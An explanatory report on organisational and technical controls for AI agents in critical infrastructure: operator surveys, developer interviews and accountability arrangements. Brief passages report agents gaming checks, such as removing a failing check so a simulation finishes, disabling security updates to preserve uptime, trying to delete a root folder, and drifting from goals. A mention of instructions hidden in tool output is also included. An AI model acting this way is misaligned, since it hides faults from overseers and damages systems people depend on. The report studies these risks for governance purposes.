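# Deploying AI agents in critical infrastructure: organisational practices and technical controls

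## What AI agents are, and what makes infrastructure different

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model plans a task, acts through other software, observes the result and repeats. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. Some infrastructure operators, which run services such as power grids, waterworks and mobile networks, have begun to use agents to find faults in these services and, in some cases, repair them. A wrong action there can cut off a town's supply or injure someone, so an operator has to consider more than whether the model is capable of the job.

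### The agent's cycle

The model only produces text, so it cannot open a log file or restart a server by itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes the two pieces of software that turn text into action. The harness repeatedly reads the model's output, carries out the action it specifies, and returns the result to the model as new input. The scaffold mainly gives the model tools and memory. A tool is a program or interface that the agent can call to read data or change something, such as a search over alarms or a command that restarts a machine. Memory is text that the software stores outside the model and adds to the model's input when it is relevant to the task.

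*From Automated to Autonomous* (2026), a research paper on self-managing telecom networks, describes an agent diagnosing a fault in the node that manages customers' data sessions. When the node raises an alarm, the agent receives it with the node's identifier and address, then searches its memory for past faults and configuration templates. It concludes that the cause is the node's limit of 100 HTTP connections, because past experience suggests the limit should be 1,000. In one comparison in the paper, total repair time was 86% lower than with manual work, though the system's designers took this measurement themselves.

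Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" to describe outputs that people would associate with planning if a person had produced them, without claiming that the outputs come from anything like human thought.

The cycle makes an agent useful because the agent can try one approach, see it fail and try another. But the agent can also base its third pass on a wrong diagnosis from its second. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) surveys research across power systems, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks. In it, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues point out that errors can accumulate in this way and that some actions have irreversible effects. Language models have many weaknesses that can cause the first error. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers, losing track of long tasks, and sensitivity to small changes in how someone words a request.

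Agents do best at writing software, where a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. Some infrastructure work is also easy to check, such as restarting a node and seeing whether it accepts connections again. But much of it is harder to check. A poor change to a pumping schedule, for example, might show up only months later, as worn bearings.

### Critical infrastructure and its equipment

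Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm public safety, health or the economy. It usually includes power, water, telecommunications, transport, health care and financial services, although each government draws up its own list.

These services run on two kinds of computing. Office IT handles email, billing, records and planning, while operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines OT as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices that do, and says it exists in all critical infrastructures. OT ranges from the controller on a single pump to the system that supervises a whole pipeline.

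NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) sets out how the two differ, and most of the differences matter for agents.

| | Office IT | Operational technology |
|---|---|---|
| First concern | Confidentiality and integrity of data | Human safety, then protection of the process |
| Timing | Some delay is usually tolerable | Response is time-critical |
| Restarting to clear a fault | Acceptable | Often unacceptable, because the process must keep running |
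| Software updates | Prompt, often automatic | After tests by vendor and operator, in an outage scheduled days or weeks ahead |
| Typical equipment lifetime | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer |

The row on restarts needs explaining because restarting is the most familiar fix in computing. When an office server hangs, the work can wait, but water keeps flowing and boilers keep heating while a controller is down. The restarted controller therefore takes over a plant whose condition has changed. If the real fault is a stuck valve or a failed sensor, the restart doesn't fix it and leaves the plant without control for a minute or two.

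NIST notes that older OT often lacks error logging, encryption and even password protection, and may not have the spare computing capacity to add them. An operator may therefore be unable to get a full record of an agent's actions from the device itself. Agents also normally work by trying something, checking the result and trying again, which is far less suitable for a boiler than for an office server.

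Some critical systems, such as a bank's payment system, are IT rather than OT. The core of a modern mobile network is also largely software, which engineers can restart with some disruption to connected customers. Several of the clearest deployment cases so far come from telecom operators, but their experience applies only partly to plants where a controller failure can injure people.

Government guidance reflects the difference. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners (nine agencies from seven countries), uses a common engineering scheme that ranks a company's systems from level 0 (sensors and motors) to level 5 (business networks). The agencies say that language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from OT, and that models at levels 0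 to 3 are mostly predictive, such as those that spot early signs of equipment failure. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". This is their judgement about reliability, and they give no failure rate.

### Automation before agents

Infrastructure has been largely automated for decades. A protective relay measures the current or voltage on a power line. If the value stays beyond a set limit for a set time, the relay opens a circuit breaker and isolates the line. No one approves this, because a person would be far too slow.

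Automatic generation control works on a longer scale. Every few seconds, software in a grid control centre works out whether its area is producing too much or too little power, and sends new targets to generators. In simplified form it calculates

$$\text{ACE} = \Delta P + \beta\,\Delta f$$

where ACE is the area control error, $\Delta P$ is the area's net exports minus the scheduled exports, $\Delta f$ is the grid's frequency minus its target, and $\beta$ is a fixed number that converts frequency into megawatts. Suppose exports are 20 MW below schedule, the frequency is 0.02 Hz low, and $\beta$ is 1,000 MW per Hz. The error is then −20 − 20 = −40 MW, and the software asks generators for about 40 MW more. Anyone with the same inputs and settings can repeat the sum.

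Engineers often keep safety shutdown systems independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in those controls cannot disable them. NIST describes a common type, the safety instrumented system, as a combination of sensors, a logic solver and final control elements such as valves. When a measurement crosses a preset threshold, the system brings the plant to a safe state, in which the equipment can remain without harm and, if the operator uses an agent, without the agent's help.

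In all of these, engineers specify the behaviour in advance. A tester can feed in a fault current, a frequency or a pressure and compare the response with the specification. A relay with the wrong setting will still follow it and trip at the wrong moment, but an engineer can find the setting, correct it and repeat the test.

Engineers have no such document to test an agent against. Its instructions are in ordinary language and often give a goal without a procedure, so the agent may pursue the goal in ways nobody expected. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. Al-Refai and colleagues say agents differ from traditional automation because they can create and execute new sequences of actions. Engineers have not tested these sequences because they did not write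 them.

Randomness adds to the difficulty. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of text, and software usually picks among them partly by chance, so the same alarm may lead to different responses at different times. Developers can reduce that variation, but they would still not have a specification of the agent's behaviour, because a slightly different wording of the alarm could change the agent's response and nobody can list all the wordings beforehand.

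Language-model agents differ from earlier automation in the breadth of work they can handle. The cycle itself is not new. Rule-based automation also has cycles, as Reid and colleagues point out, and so do chess engines and self-driving cars. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents in network operations, describes the novelty as a single loop that can read, reason and act across work that operators used to split among many systems. The connection-limit fault shows why this breadth is attractive. The researchers also compared their agent with a rule-based decision tree, which checks whether a machine answers, then whether its software is running, then whether its links are up. A tree with only those checks would find nothing wrong with a node that is up and connected but misconfigured.

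The Japanese mobile company NTT DOCOMO has divided its work along this line. Its announcement, *DOCOMO Begins Commercial Deployment of Agentic AI System for Network Maintenance* (2026), describes preconfigured automation for failures with an established procedure, and an agent system for the complex failures that used to need several engineers. The division is sensible, but it leaves the agent with the faults for which nobody has written down the right answer, which makes its answers hardest to check.

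### From advice to action

How much this matters depends on what happens to the agent's answer. In an invented but ordinary case, a mobile operator runs an agent over its core network, and one evening a node stops accepting new data sessions. The agent reads the alarm, queries the logs, finds that the node's memory is full, and concludes that a restart would clear it.

In its first months, the agent's tools can only read data. It sends the diagnosis and the proposed restart to an engineer, who checks both, moves traffic to another node, and restarts the machine herself. This is called advisory use, because the agent recommends an action and a person carries it out. DOCOMO's maintenance system, which went live on 4 February 2026, works this way. It analyses traffic and alarms from more than a million network devices and shows maintenance engineers suspected fault locations and recommended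 actions. The company reports that response times for complex failures fell by more than half, but not how often engineers rejected the recommendations. The rejection rate would be better evidence of whether the agent could safely carry out the next step alone.

Suppose the invented operator is satisfied with the advice. It gives the agent a restart tool, but sets the harness to hold every call to that tool until the engineer on duty accepts it. This is human approval (many authors call it "human in the loop"), which means that a named person must accept an action before the agent carries it out. A person still agrees to every restart, but the agent now has access that can take a node out of service, and only the approval step prevents a bad proposal from affecting the equipment. The engineer also no longer does the job by hand, so she loses a chance to notice that the traffic has not moved.

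Some months later the operator removes the checkpoint for this one kind of restart. The agent finds that the node's memory is full, restarts the node and writes a log entry. This is closed-loop use, in which the agent's output changes equipment or systems without a person approving each action. If the engineer watches the agent and can intervene, this is also human supervision, or "human on the loop", but closed-loop use can also run with nobody watching.

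Supervision gives limited protection when an agent acts quickly. If the restart begins a second after the diagnosis, the engineer cannot stop it and can only prevent the next one. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before staff notice them. They use "human-in-the-loop" both for recommendations that pass through an operator's existing change process and for intervention points in a system that is already altering its own control logic, so an operator who promises a human in the loop may mean either.

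Telecom standards draw nearly the same boundary. According to the text reproduced in iTecSpec's *MDA in management loop*, a human operator makes the decision in an open loop, and the system that receives the analysis makes it in a closed loop.

Deutsche Telekom has crossed that boundary for one task. Its *AI agents for mobile network* (2025) describes three cooperating agents: one searches public sources for coming events and estimates the crowds, a second checks whether nearby antennas can cope and recommends measures, and a third carries out the measures, for example by reallocating network resources. Geelen's *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* reports that the system triggered over 100 remediation actions by itself at Christmas markets in its first month. During the February carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites and adjusted the five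 that reached peak load.

These are the company's own figures, and they are not fully consistent. In the earlier statement, processes fell from roughly an hour to a few minutes; in the later one, they fell from hours to around a minute. Neither includes a count of actions that made things worse. Engineers can also presumably undo a bad antenna setting at a street festival, whereas some actions on a power grid or in a hospital cannot be undone.

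An operator may have advisory and autonomous uses under way at once. Four months after its advisory system went live, NTT DOCOMO (2026) announced that it intended to use a different product, Nokia's MantaRay AutoPilot, to reach a level of automation at which AI manages the network without human intervention.

The invented agent could have kept the same model from its first recommendation to its first unapproved restart. The operator changed three layers around the model: who decides, what the agent can do, and what happens when it goes wrong. At first an engineer at the machine made the decision, then an engineer at a checkpoint, and finally whoever removed the checkpoint. The operator should be able to name that person, which is harder once agents from several organisations act on one another. The agent also went from reading logs to restarting nodes, so the limits on its tools and access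 began to matter as much as its judgement. The consequences of a mistake grew from wasting a few minutes of an engineer's time to disconnecting customers. If the agent then restarts the next node as well, someone must be able to stop it and run the network without it.

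## What operators report about their use of agents

DOCOMO and Deutsche Telekom each described their own systems and chose which figures to publish. Adoption surveys, interviews with people who build agents, and executives' accounts of whole industries cover many more companies but contain little about how agents behave on live equipment.

### A study across five sectors

In August 2026 the Internet Security Alliance, a US industry group, began publishing a study of AI in defence, energy, health care, financial services and IT. Its president, Larry Clinton, writes that the alliance drew on chief information security officers, the executives responsible for protecting a company's data and systems. It put four questions to them:

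1. What policy gaps and challenges in cybersecurity does AI create for privately owned infrastructure?
2. What policies would close those gaps at a cost that industry and government can sustain?
3. What further policies does each sector need?
4. How can industry and government best assure effective governance of cybersecurity?

These are questions about policy, so the answers contain more about missing standards than about the daily work of agents. The alliance fed the five sector reports into AI tools, which identified eight areas of agreement. In Clinton's second post they are, in substance:

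1. Companies are adopting AI faster than they can govern it, and this includes the most capable ones.
2. Agents need different governance from earlier AI because they act for themselves, with their own credentials and tools.
3. Most of the risk lies around the model, in permissions, tools, data connections and monitoring.
4. Annual assessments and one-off certificates cannot vouch for systems that change between reviews.
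5. Attackers move faster than human review. Where there is physical equipment, isolating a compromised part often means interrupting the service.
6. The main threats are fraud, impersonation, tampering with training data and break-ins through suppliers, all on a larger scale than before.
7. Smaller organisations cannot carry the burden alone.
8. All five sectors prefer incentives and risk-based requirements to uniform mandates, and they hold company boards accountable for AI risk.

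Operators' concerns about failure differed by sector. In energy, a failure could injure people or cut off supply, and in health care it could harm patients or keep them from treatment. Defence companies worry about classified information and national security, while financial firms worry about a loss of confidence that spreads from one institution to the rest. IT companies often run systems that the other four sectors depend on. Giving an agent too much access might therefore have very different results at a utility and a bank.

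Clinton gives no number of participants, but it was probably small. The defence, energy, IT and finance papers each rest on one executive's presentation to the alliance's board in July 2026, with points from the board's discussion added. JR Williamson, the speaker in the alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), is chief information security officer at the contractor Leidos. He also chairs the alliance's board. The other three speakers hold different posts:

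- Mike Woods, in *Trusted AI for the Energy and Industrial Sector* (2026), is a cybersecurity vice president at GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment.
- Kris Lovejoy, in *AI and Cybersecurity in the IT Infrastructure Sector* (2026), is head of strategy at Kyndryl, which runs computer systems for other companies.
- Jon Brickey, in *AI and Cybersecurity in Financial Services* (2026), is Mastercard's "cybersecurity evangelist".

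The energy account comes from a supplier to utilities. Clinton stresses that the organisations prepared their reviews separately and share no regulator or threat model. But the four speakers answered the same questions before the same board, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected people would be.

The AI tools may also have made the agreement look more complete than it was. Clinton reports that every sector prefers incentives to uniform mandates, yet Lovejoy wants compulsory inventories of AI systems and agents, and Williamson wants to tie defence contracts to an AI certificate. Clinton places most of the risk outside the model, whereas Williamson counts output that is fluent but wrong, and people's readiness to rely on it, among the three most serious risks in defence. Woods hardly mentions agents. The AI he describes is used to assist with coding, inspect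 wind-turbine blades, predict maintenance needs, and inform grid management and the dispatch of field crews.

The alliance also favoured a policy from the start, which Clinton calls the Cybersecurity Social Contract. Under it, companies demonstrate good security practice, and government offers incentives, legal certainty and shared services instead of relying mainly on detailed rules. According to the Internet Security Alliance, he said in a Geneva debate in May 2026 that the traditional regulatory model "obviously has not worked". The finding that all five sectors want incentives deserves the least weight of the eight findings because it matches what the alliance already argued.

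Clinton's fourth post describes a bargain in which boards would take charge of AI risk, and companies would run simulated attacks on their systems, record where models and training data came from, and report incidents. In return, the companies could qualify for government contracts, protection from liability or tax relief. The alliance scheduled a briefing for 2 September 2026, where the executives were to present their work to congressional staff.

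### What the executives say about agents

The executives' remarks about their own companies are more useful than the list of agreed findings. Lovejoy is the most direct about how far agents have progressed. She says the ones she sees coordinate and automate workflows, are "typically semi-autonomous", and have not really reached full autonomy in production. Her company, Kyndryl, builds and deploys AI for customers, so it has little reason to understate agents' progress. Deutsche Telekom's antenna agents look like an exception, although Lovejoy may reserve "fully autonomous" for something broader than a single narrow task.

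She also says that the fixed rules Kyndryl lays over its agents have limited effect and that agents operate outside their intended parameters. She doesn't say how often this happens or what damage it does. In one of her examples, the target was data rather than an agent, and someone manipulated a collection of information that was used in emergency-response decisions. An attacker who can do that may be able to redirect crews without accessing the dispatch system.

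Brickey says AI in finance is moving from recommending actions to taking them. Mastercard bought an AI company about fifteen years ago to spot fraud, and such software gives each transaction a risk score. Agents can now make the payment itself. He mentions a first such payment in Australia a few months before his talk, and says AI is also starting to act in fraud operations, compliance and customer service.

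He argues for giving machines more authority because human review slows defenders down. Mastercard uses advanced models to look for weaknesses in software, and a person reviews each one they find. If attackers use similar models without waiting for human review, he argues, defenders will lose. He would begin with human review of important decisions and let machines act alone only as evidence of their reliability accumulates. That order is sensible, but he gives no error rate at which Mastercard would let a machine decide alone. Speed is also a much better argument for automatically blocking a suspicious payment than for automatically opening a valve, because the valve's operator may have hours to decide.

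Williamson ranks eight risks for defence by combined likelihood and impact, and puts connecting agents to tools first. An agent with tools can act on a wrong answer. He is especially concerned about the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside tools. A company may connect an agent to a tool that nobody has vetted, or leave its permissions open after a task ends. An attacker can also hide instructions in the text that a tool returns. The Internet Security Alliance's defence paper has no incident counts to support the ranking, so it rests on Williamson's judgement as an experienced executive.

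Woods says that operators usually respond to an intrusion in operational technology by shutting down the site and then repairing it. He wants ways to isolate one compromised component while the rest keeps running. Without them, if an agent with access to several machines began to misbehave, an operator would have to choose between shutting down the site and leaving the agent running.

Clinton's third post adds three problems that any operator of agents could face. Agents increasingly arrive inside products bought for other reasons, so a company may have agents that nobody decided to deploy. Agents also commonly keep their credentials and connections after their purpose has ended. And companies cannot reliably reconstruct what information a system had, or how it was configured, when it made a past decision. Clinton lists these among eight policy gaps, none of which he argues a single company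 can close. The others include the lack of a common vocabulary, the lack of legal protection for sharing information about attacks, and a shortage of independent assessors.

A company can close some of these gaps itself, for example by cancelling a retired agent's password, though it can't write a national standard alone. Kyndryl already keeps an agent register, which Lovejoy cites as proof that a large company can do so. The missing record of past decisions is harder to fix, since she too regards it as an unsolved technical problem.

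### What developers worry about

The people who build agents see the risks differently. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for about an hour each. The most common product areas were customer support and IT, with seven developers each, and internal corporate services, with six. At least one developer's agent handled bank transactions, but the study covers software teams, and none of its examples involves a control room.

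Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles, such as privacy or reliability, that seemed most concerning for the product. Each then ranked five risks and drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk that the team had tried to reduce. The diagram has the risk in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. For a deleted database, the developer would list what might make the agent delete it and how to prevent that, then the consequences and how to limit the damage.

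| Concern | Developers who raised it, of 35 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate output, worse over many steps | 19 |
| Actions that are hard to explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of personal or proprietary information | 14 |
| Harm to connected tools and systems, or attacks through them | 10 |
| An agent breaking its own rules | 8 |
| Behaviour that is hard to reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for an agent's actions | 8 |
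| Errors that build up across components | 7 |
| Delays that build up across components | 4 |
| Outsiders gaining access to the agent | 3 |

The counts show how many people talked about a subject, so a low number doesn't mean that the others had dismissed it. Still, the developers' emphasis differed from that of the security executives. Williamson put tool connections first, partly because of attackers, while the developers talked most about agents making mistakes with no attacker involved. An infrastructure operator has to worry about both attacks and agents' own mistakes. One developer's IT agent drew the attention of IBM's security team by trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which holds everything else on the machine.

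When explaining their rankings, 14 developers considered whether a risk would spoil the agent's work, 13 whether it would put users off, and 12 how severe a failure in production would be. Eleven mentioned the legal or financial consequences of breaking regulations. The developers paid less attention to effects further from the product, such as job losses. One developer prioritised leaks of proprietary data because nobody knew how to fix them.

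Developers did not always have time to deal with the risks they recognised. Twenty-two said that safeguards added engineering work, and 15 described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their job. One of them depended on another team's tool, which had a security flaw that the other team did not consider urgent. A utility that buys its agent from a supplier could easily be in the same position, with less influence over the people who can fix the flaw.

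Developers most often made agents safer by making them less flexible. Fifteen used fixed steps or restricted outputs, and one had turned an agent into a predefined workflow. Others limited their agents' tools, gave them easier problems or required a person's approval. Lee and colleagues see a conflict here, because these measures reduce risk by removing the qualities that made agents attractive. That may be a good trade for critical infrastructure, because if a fixed workflow can do the job, the operator regains a system that engineers can test against a specification.

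Fourteen developers also used software to check what the agent did, often with a second language model as the judge. But 17 worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, since many of these also ran on language models. Ten struggled to assess the risks, for example because they had no agreed correct answers to test against. The researchers recorded these reported difficulties but did not measure whether any safeguard worked.

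The sample probably makes the industry look more attentive to risk than it is, because Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on the risks of agents, at a company with an AI ethics board and its own governance software. Three of the people who coded the interviews worked for IBM at the time, although researchers from outside the company helped develop the themes.

### How many firms have adopted agents

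S&P Global (2026) reports higher adoption of agentic AI in the energy sector than across all industries. Its 451 Research unit surveyed IT and business staff at utilities and oil and gas companies, and 27% said that agentic AI was "fully integrated" across their organisation, compared with 18% for all industries. Another 33% said that specific departments or projects had adopted it, compared with 27% for all industries. The article gives no sample size for the energy firms, so it is unclear how much of the difference might be due to chance.

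"Fully integrated" describes how widely a company has introduced a technology, whereas closed-loop use depends on what an agent may change without approval. A utility that gave every department an agent to search documents and draft reports could truthfully call the technology fully integrated, even if no agent could control a pump. A single agent that opens and closes a valve without approval would be closed-loop use, even if the company had no other agents.

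Other answers in the survey support this reading. Only 24% of the energy firms said they had fully integrated rules-based AI, a smaller share than for agents, although utilities have relied on rule-based automation for decades. Respondents were presumably thinking of recent AI projects rather than older automation such as substation relays. The most common general use of AI was summarising text, reported by 78% of companies.

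Energy firms also told S&P Global that about a quarter of the AI projects they funded in the previous year aimed for full autonomy, meaning that the AI would eventually act without human intervention. Another 25% aimed to let the AI act under predefined conditions. These figures are more relevant to closed-loop use, but they describe intentions and cover AI projects of every kind. Energy firms classed 37% of the previous year's AI projects as successfully deployed and 34% as terminated, compared with a termination rate of 26% across all industries.

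A survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, gives lower figures for organisations in general. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports that 15% of the 1,878 IT and security practitioners surveyed worldwide said their organisation had fully adopted agentic AI, and 23% said it had partly done so. The combined 38% is not far from S&P Global's 45% for all industries, given the different wording. Ponemon defined agentic AI as able to "learn on its own", which many agents built on language models don't do after deployment, so some respondents may have left out systems that S&P Global's respondents would have counted.

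In the Ponemon survey, 43% of respondents said that their organisation lacked proper controls for agentic AI. That may well be true, and the IBM developers reported something similar. But OpenText, which sponsored the survey, sells security software and benefits when customers feel unprepared. A sponsor can influence which questions go into a survey and which answers get publicity.

Security Management reports that 66% of respondents using agentic AI said agents make it harder to detect intruders, but the explanation it quotes from Ponemon's report concerns attackers who use agents to imitate legitimate behaviour. It is therefore unclear whether the question was about respondents' own agents hiding intrusions or about attackers having better tools.

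In the survey, 65% of top executives said their organisation had the means to respond when someone misuses AI tools to leak data or feeds them malicious instructions, compared with 35% of staff and technicians. An operator's reported readiness therefore depends heavily on whom researchers ask. The survey doesn't settle which group was right. Executives may know of plans that technicians have never seen, or technicians may know that the plans don't work.

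### Who is missing

The Internet Security Alliance's five sectors include health care but not water, transport or telecommunications. S&P Global covers utilities but groups them with oil and gas companies, so its figures can't show whether waterworks use agents differently from refineries. In health care, doctors and nurses may use AI without their security chief's knowledge, and any count based on what management knows would miss this use. The American Medical Association describes health professionals turning to unsanctioned tools to work faster.

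Small operators are also easy to overlook. Kyndryl, Mastercard, GE Vernova, Leidos and IBM can all pay for specialists. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that small, rural and independent hospitals are far behind larger ones even in predictive AI, an older and simpler technology than agents. A rural hospital or small-town waterworks that adopts an agent will probably buy it from a supplier and have few staff who can question how it works.

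The largest gap in this evidence is that it leaves out control-room staff, maintenance engineers and field crews, who would be the first to notice an agent recommending the wrong repair. The executives are responsible for security or strategy, the IBM developers build software, and the Ponemon respondents work in IT. Some of S&P Global's business respondents may run plants, but it doesn't report their answers separately. The interview studies cover public officials and software teams, but not control rooms.

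## Who decides and who is accountable

Before restarting a machine, an engineer knows that if she picks the wrong one, she may have to explain herself and could lose her access or her job. An AI agent has no job to lose, and DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that this leaves a gap in how organisations normally control delegated work. When an agent causes harm, the consequences fall on the people and organisations responsible for it. They can change the agent's model, restrict its tools or shut it down, but the prospect of this doesn't make an agent careful in the way that the risk of dismissal can for a person.

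DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, takes his main example from scientific computing. An agent must get a physics simulation that keeps failing to finish. It could do this by tolerating larger numerical errors or by removing the check that revealed the problem. Either change would complete the task but hide a fault that matters to the scientists. An agent told to keep a pumping station running might raise an alarm threshold for the same reason.

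One objection is that the law could treat agents like autopilots, for which it holds the manufacturer and the airline responsible. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but points out that liability can influence an agent only through what the organisation does beforehand. If a company hasn't limited the agent's access or arranged for anyone to check its actions, liability mostly determines who pays afterwards. He proposes that the process that suggests an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it. His paper argues for this without measurements, but Reid and colleagues note that organisations have long divided duties among staff so that nobody can both start and approve an important action.

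### From proposal to retirement

An operator can apply the same principle to the decision to use an agent in the first place. Organisations arrange the steps differently, but a complete process would look roughly like this:

| Step | Who acts | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The department that wants the agent | Its purpose, and the tools and data it needs |
| Risk review | Security, safety and data protection specialists | Failures considered, and limits on the agent |
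| Ownership | A manager who accepts responsibility | The owner's name, and a deputy's |
| Registration | The owner, with a check by a central team | An entry in the agent register |
| Approval | Someone outside the department | The decision, its conditions and its expiry date |
| Periodic review | The owner and an outside reviewer | Changes in the agent's use and access, and any incidents |
| Retirement | The owner, IT staff and the supplier | Accounts and connections closed, and where the logs are |

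Approval here means permission to put the agent into service, which is separate from a person's approval of each action.

At the invented mobile operator, the network operations department would propose the restart agent. The most basic failure at this stage is that nobody makes a proposal, because nobody knows an agent is coming. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, the sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act, a US bill of September 2026, say this can happen when employees switch agents on, other companies' software contains them, or outside vendors bring them in.

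Suppose a routine update to the mobile operator's alarm software adds an assistant that can close fault tickets. The purchasing department approved the software years earlier, and nobody recognises the update as a new agent. An operator can reduce this risk with contracts that require suppliers to declare any agent in a product and to leave new ones switched off until the operator has reviewed them. A small waterworks may lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

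A risk review can fail if it looks at the agent in isolation. In a case study in Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI*, SEEK, which runs online job marketplaces in Asia and the Pacific, warns of the natural tendency to concentrate on how well each agent does its own task. An agent can do that task perfectly and still cause trouble by exceeding its scope or affecting other systems. The restart agent might correctly identify a faulty node every time and still disconnect customers by restarting a node to which a second agent has just moved their traffic.

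The Australian Government's technical standard for AI has an addendum on agents that requires government agencies to make a person accountable for an AI agent's decisions, even when the agent acts by itself over many steps. The addendum suggests that agencies define which decisions each agent makes, keep records that an auditor can trace to the agent's actions, and decide who is accountable for data exchanged with outside systems. These details are listed under the words "may include", so agencies could comply in very different ways.

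Naming an owner for an agent achieves little if that person cannot stop it. The head of network operations would be a reasonable owner for the restart agent, because she already answers for the network and can take the agent out of service. The developer who built it probably can't do either. Reid and colleagues say that someone should answer for the agent's actions, for the business process it carries out and for the limits on it. In a large company, these responsibilities could fall to three departments, each of which might assume that another is in charge. Ownership also lapses when the owner changes jobs and nobody takes over her agents.

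The agent register is the organisation's list of its agents, with each one's owner, purpose, access and retirement date. To keep one, the organisation must be able to tell its agents apart. The Australian Government requires agencies to give each agent a unique identity, with its own role, responsibilities and access. If three agents share one account, the log can't show which of them restarted a node. The register also goes out of date whenever someone changes an agent without reporting it. Agents can also start other agents to share out work. Listing every short-lived copy would be pointless, but the register can state whether an agent may create others. Reid and colleagues advise that the new agents should generally receive only some of their creator's permissions.

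Approval loses its value when the agent's job later expands. If a committee last reviewed the restart agent when it could only read logs, nobody outside the department has agreed to let it take a node out of service. An approval that lists the agent's tools and lapses when they change would prevent this.

Periodic review is meant to catch slower changes. SEEK describes agents that improve their own measurable results in ways that undermine what the company wanted, a problem it calls goal drift. If managers judge a repair agent by how quickly it clears faults, the agent might keep restarting nodes without finding the software error that causes the faults. Each restart would look sensible by itself, so a reviewer would need several months of records to see the pattern.

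Operators should expect to retire agents often. The energy firms in S&P Global's survey had terminated many AI projects, and the Governance Institute of Australia cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. When an employee leaves, the personnel department has a leaving date and a list of things to collect, but a cancelled project may have neither. The team moves on and the agent's account stays open, which is the problem Clinton described for the Internet Security Alliance. An attacker who finds the unmonitored account can then reach whatever the agent could.

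SEEK recommends that companies withdraw an agent's access as soon as each task ends, which would leave little to clean up. For an agent that runs for years, the owner can set a retirement date at the start, so the account closes unless someone renews it. In infrastructure, an agent could then shut down in the middle of a fault because staff forgot the date, so they need a warning well beforehand.

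### A central board or the departments

Several of these steps need someone from outside the department that wants the agent. A company can put those people on a central board that reviews every agent, or spread the responsibility across departments. The interviews most relevant to this choice took place in German public offices, where the work is mostly administrative.

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six agencies: three federal, two state and one municipal. Schmitz conducted all the interviews, using a guide designed to take about 30 minutes. He explained what an agent is, then asked how the agency approved and monitored digital projects and what would have to change for agents. The researchers grouped the answers by theme. All six had volunteered through a course on AI in the public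 sector that Schmitz coordinated. Most people on the course did not volunteer, often because of concerns about information security or privacy.

The officials described well-established oversight mainly where the law required it. Separate units or individuals handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and many of them could veto a project. Only one official knew of a body in their agency with formal authority over AI specifically.

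Project teams went to these units when something changed, such as a new kind of data, a new feature, or a move from a trial to an internal prototype. Oversight generally stopped once a unit approved a project. Officials often described the relationship as adversarial, because the units took little part in development and then sent projects back for repeated changes. Some teams scaled back their plans before the units saw them, which officials called self-censorship. As a result, reviewers may never learn what the department wants to do next.

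Officials reported that projects were more successful when legal and security specialists sat on the steering team from the start, or when AI specialists from different units formed informal networks. However, staff outside the digital units had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and many saw supervising imperfect software as one more burden.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents will make oversight harder. A project might need a decision from the data protection unit a few times a year, whereas an agent can produce events throughout the day that need attention. Passing each one to a separate unit would cost too much, so the departments that use agents have to supervise them. These departments also know what a good result looks like. A technical team can measure how often a permit-processing agent finishes its task, but someone who handles permits is more likely to notice that it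 has misread a building rule.

The researchers think some oversight has to remain central rather than being left entirely to departments, because staff who both work with an agent and oversee it may let it influence their judgement. Central specialists could also test agents before use and carry out occasional audits. The researchers call this arrangement centrally coordinated but diffused through the organisation.

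Schmitz and colleagues say they found strong evidence that existing structures will struggle with agents. Six volunteer officials from one country can't support a claim that strong, especially as the researchers had formed the hypothesis from earlier literature. The officials had mainly worked with ordinary digital projects and simpler AI, so their comments about agents were largely forecasts. Their complaint about one-off approvals is more persuasive, because they had seen those fail, and American security executives reached a similar conclusion about annual assessments.

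A central board sees every agent an infrastructure operator uses, so it can notice when two will interfere with each other. It also has no savings target that depends on approving an agent. But a board that meets monthly can't follow an agent that acts every minute, and its members may not know why a particular pump mustn't start twice in ten minutes. The staff who run the pump know this and are there when the agent acts, although their department may also be the one that stands to gain from the agent.

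An operator could therefore let departments supervise their own agents, while a central team keeps the register, sets minimum limits and audits the departments. The central team would also need the power to stop an agent even if its department objects. This would meet DeBardeleben's condition, because people other than those who proposed an agent would also check it.

SEEK has tried a version of this arrangement for office work. Any employee can create an agent on a platform the company controls, and the agent can reach only the data the employee may already see. Employees start with minimal permissions and can earn more through an assessment. SEEK trains all its staff in AI, including how to judge when an agent needs supervision. It is also considering whether supervisors should have to demonstrate their ability before overseeing more powerful agents. The company says early signs are encouraging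 and unauthorised use of AI appears contained, because its own platform is easier to use than outside tools. It gives no figures, and it was one of the paper's sponsors.

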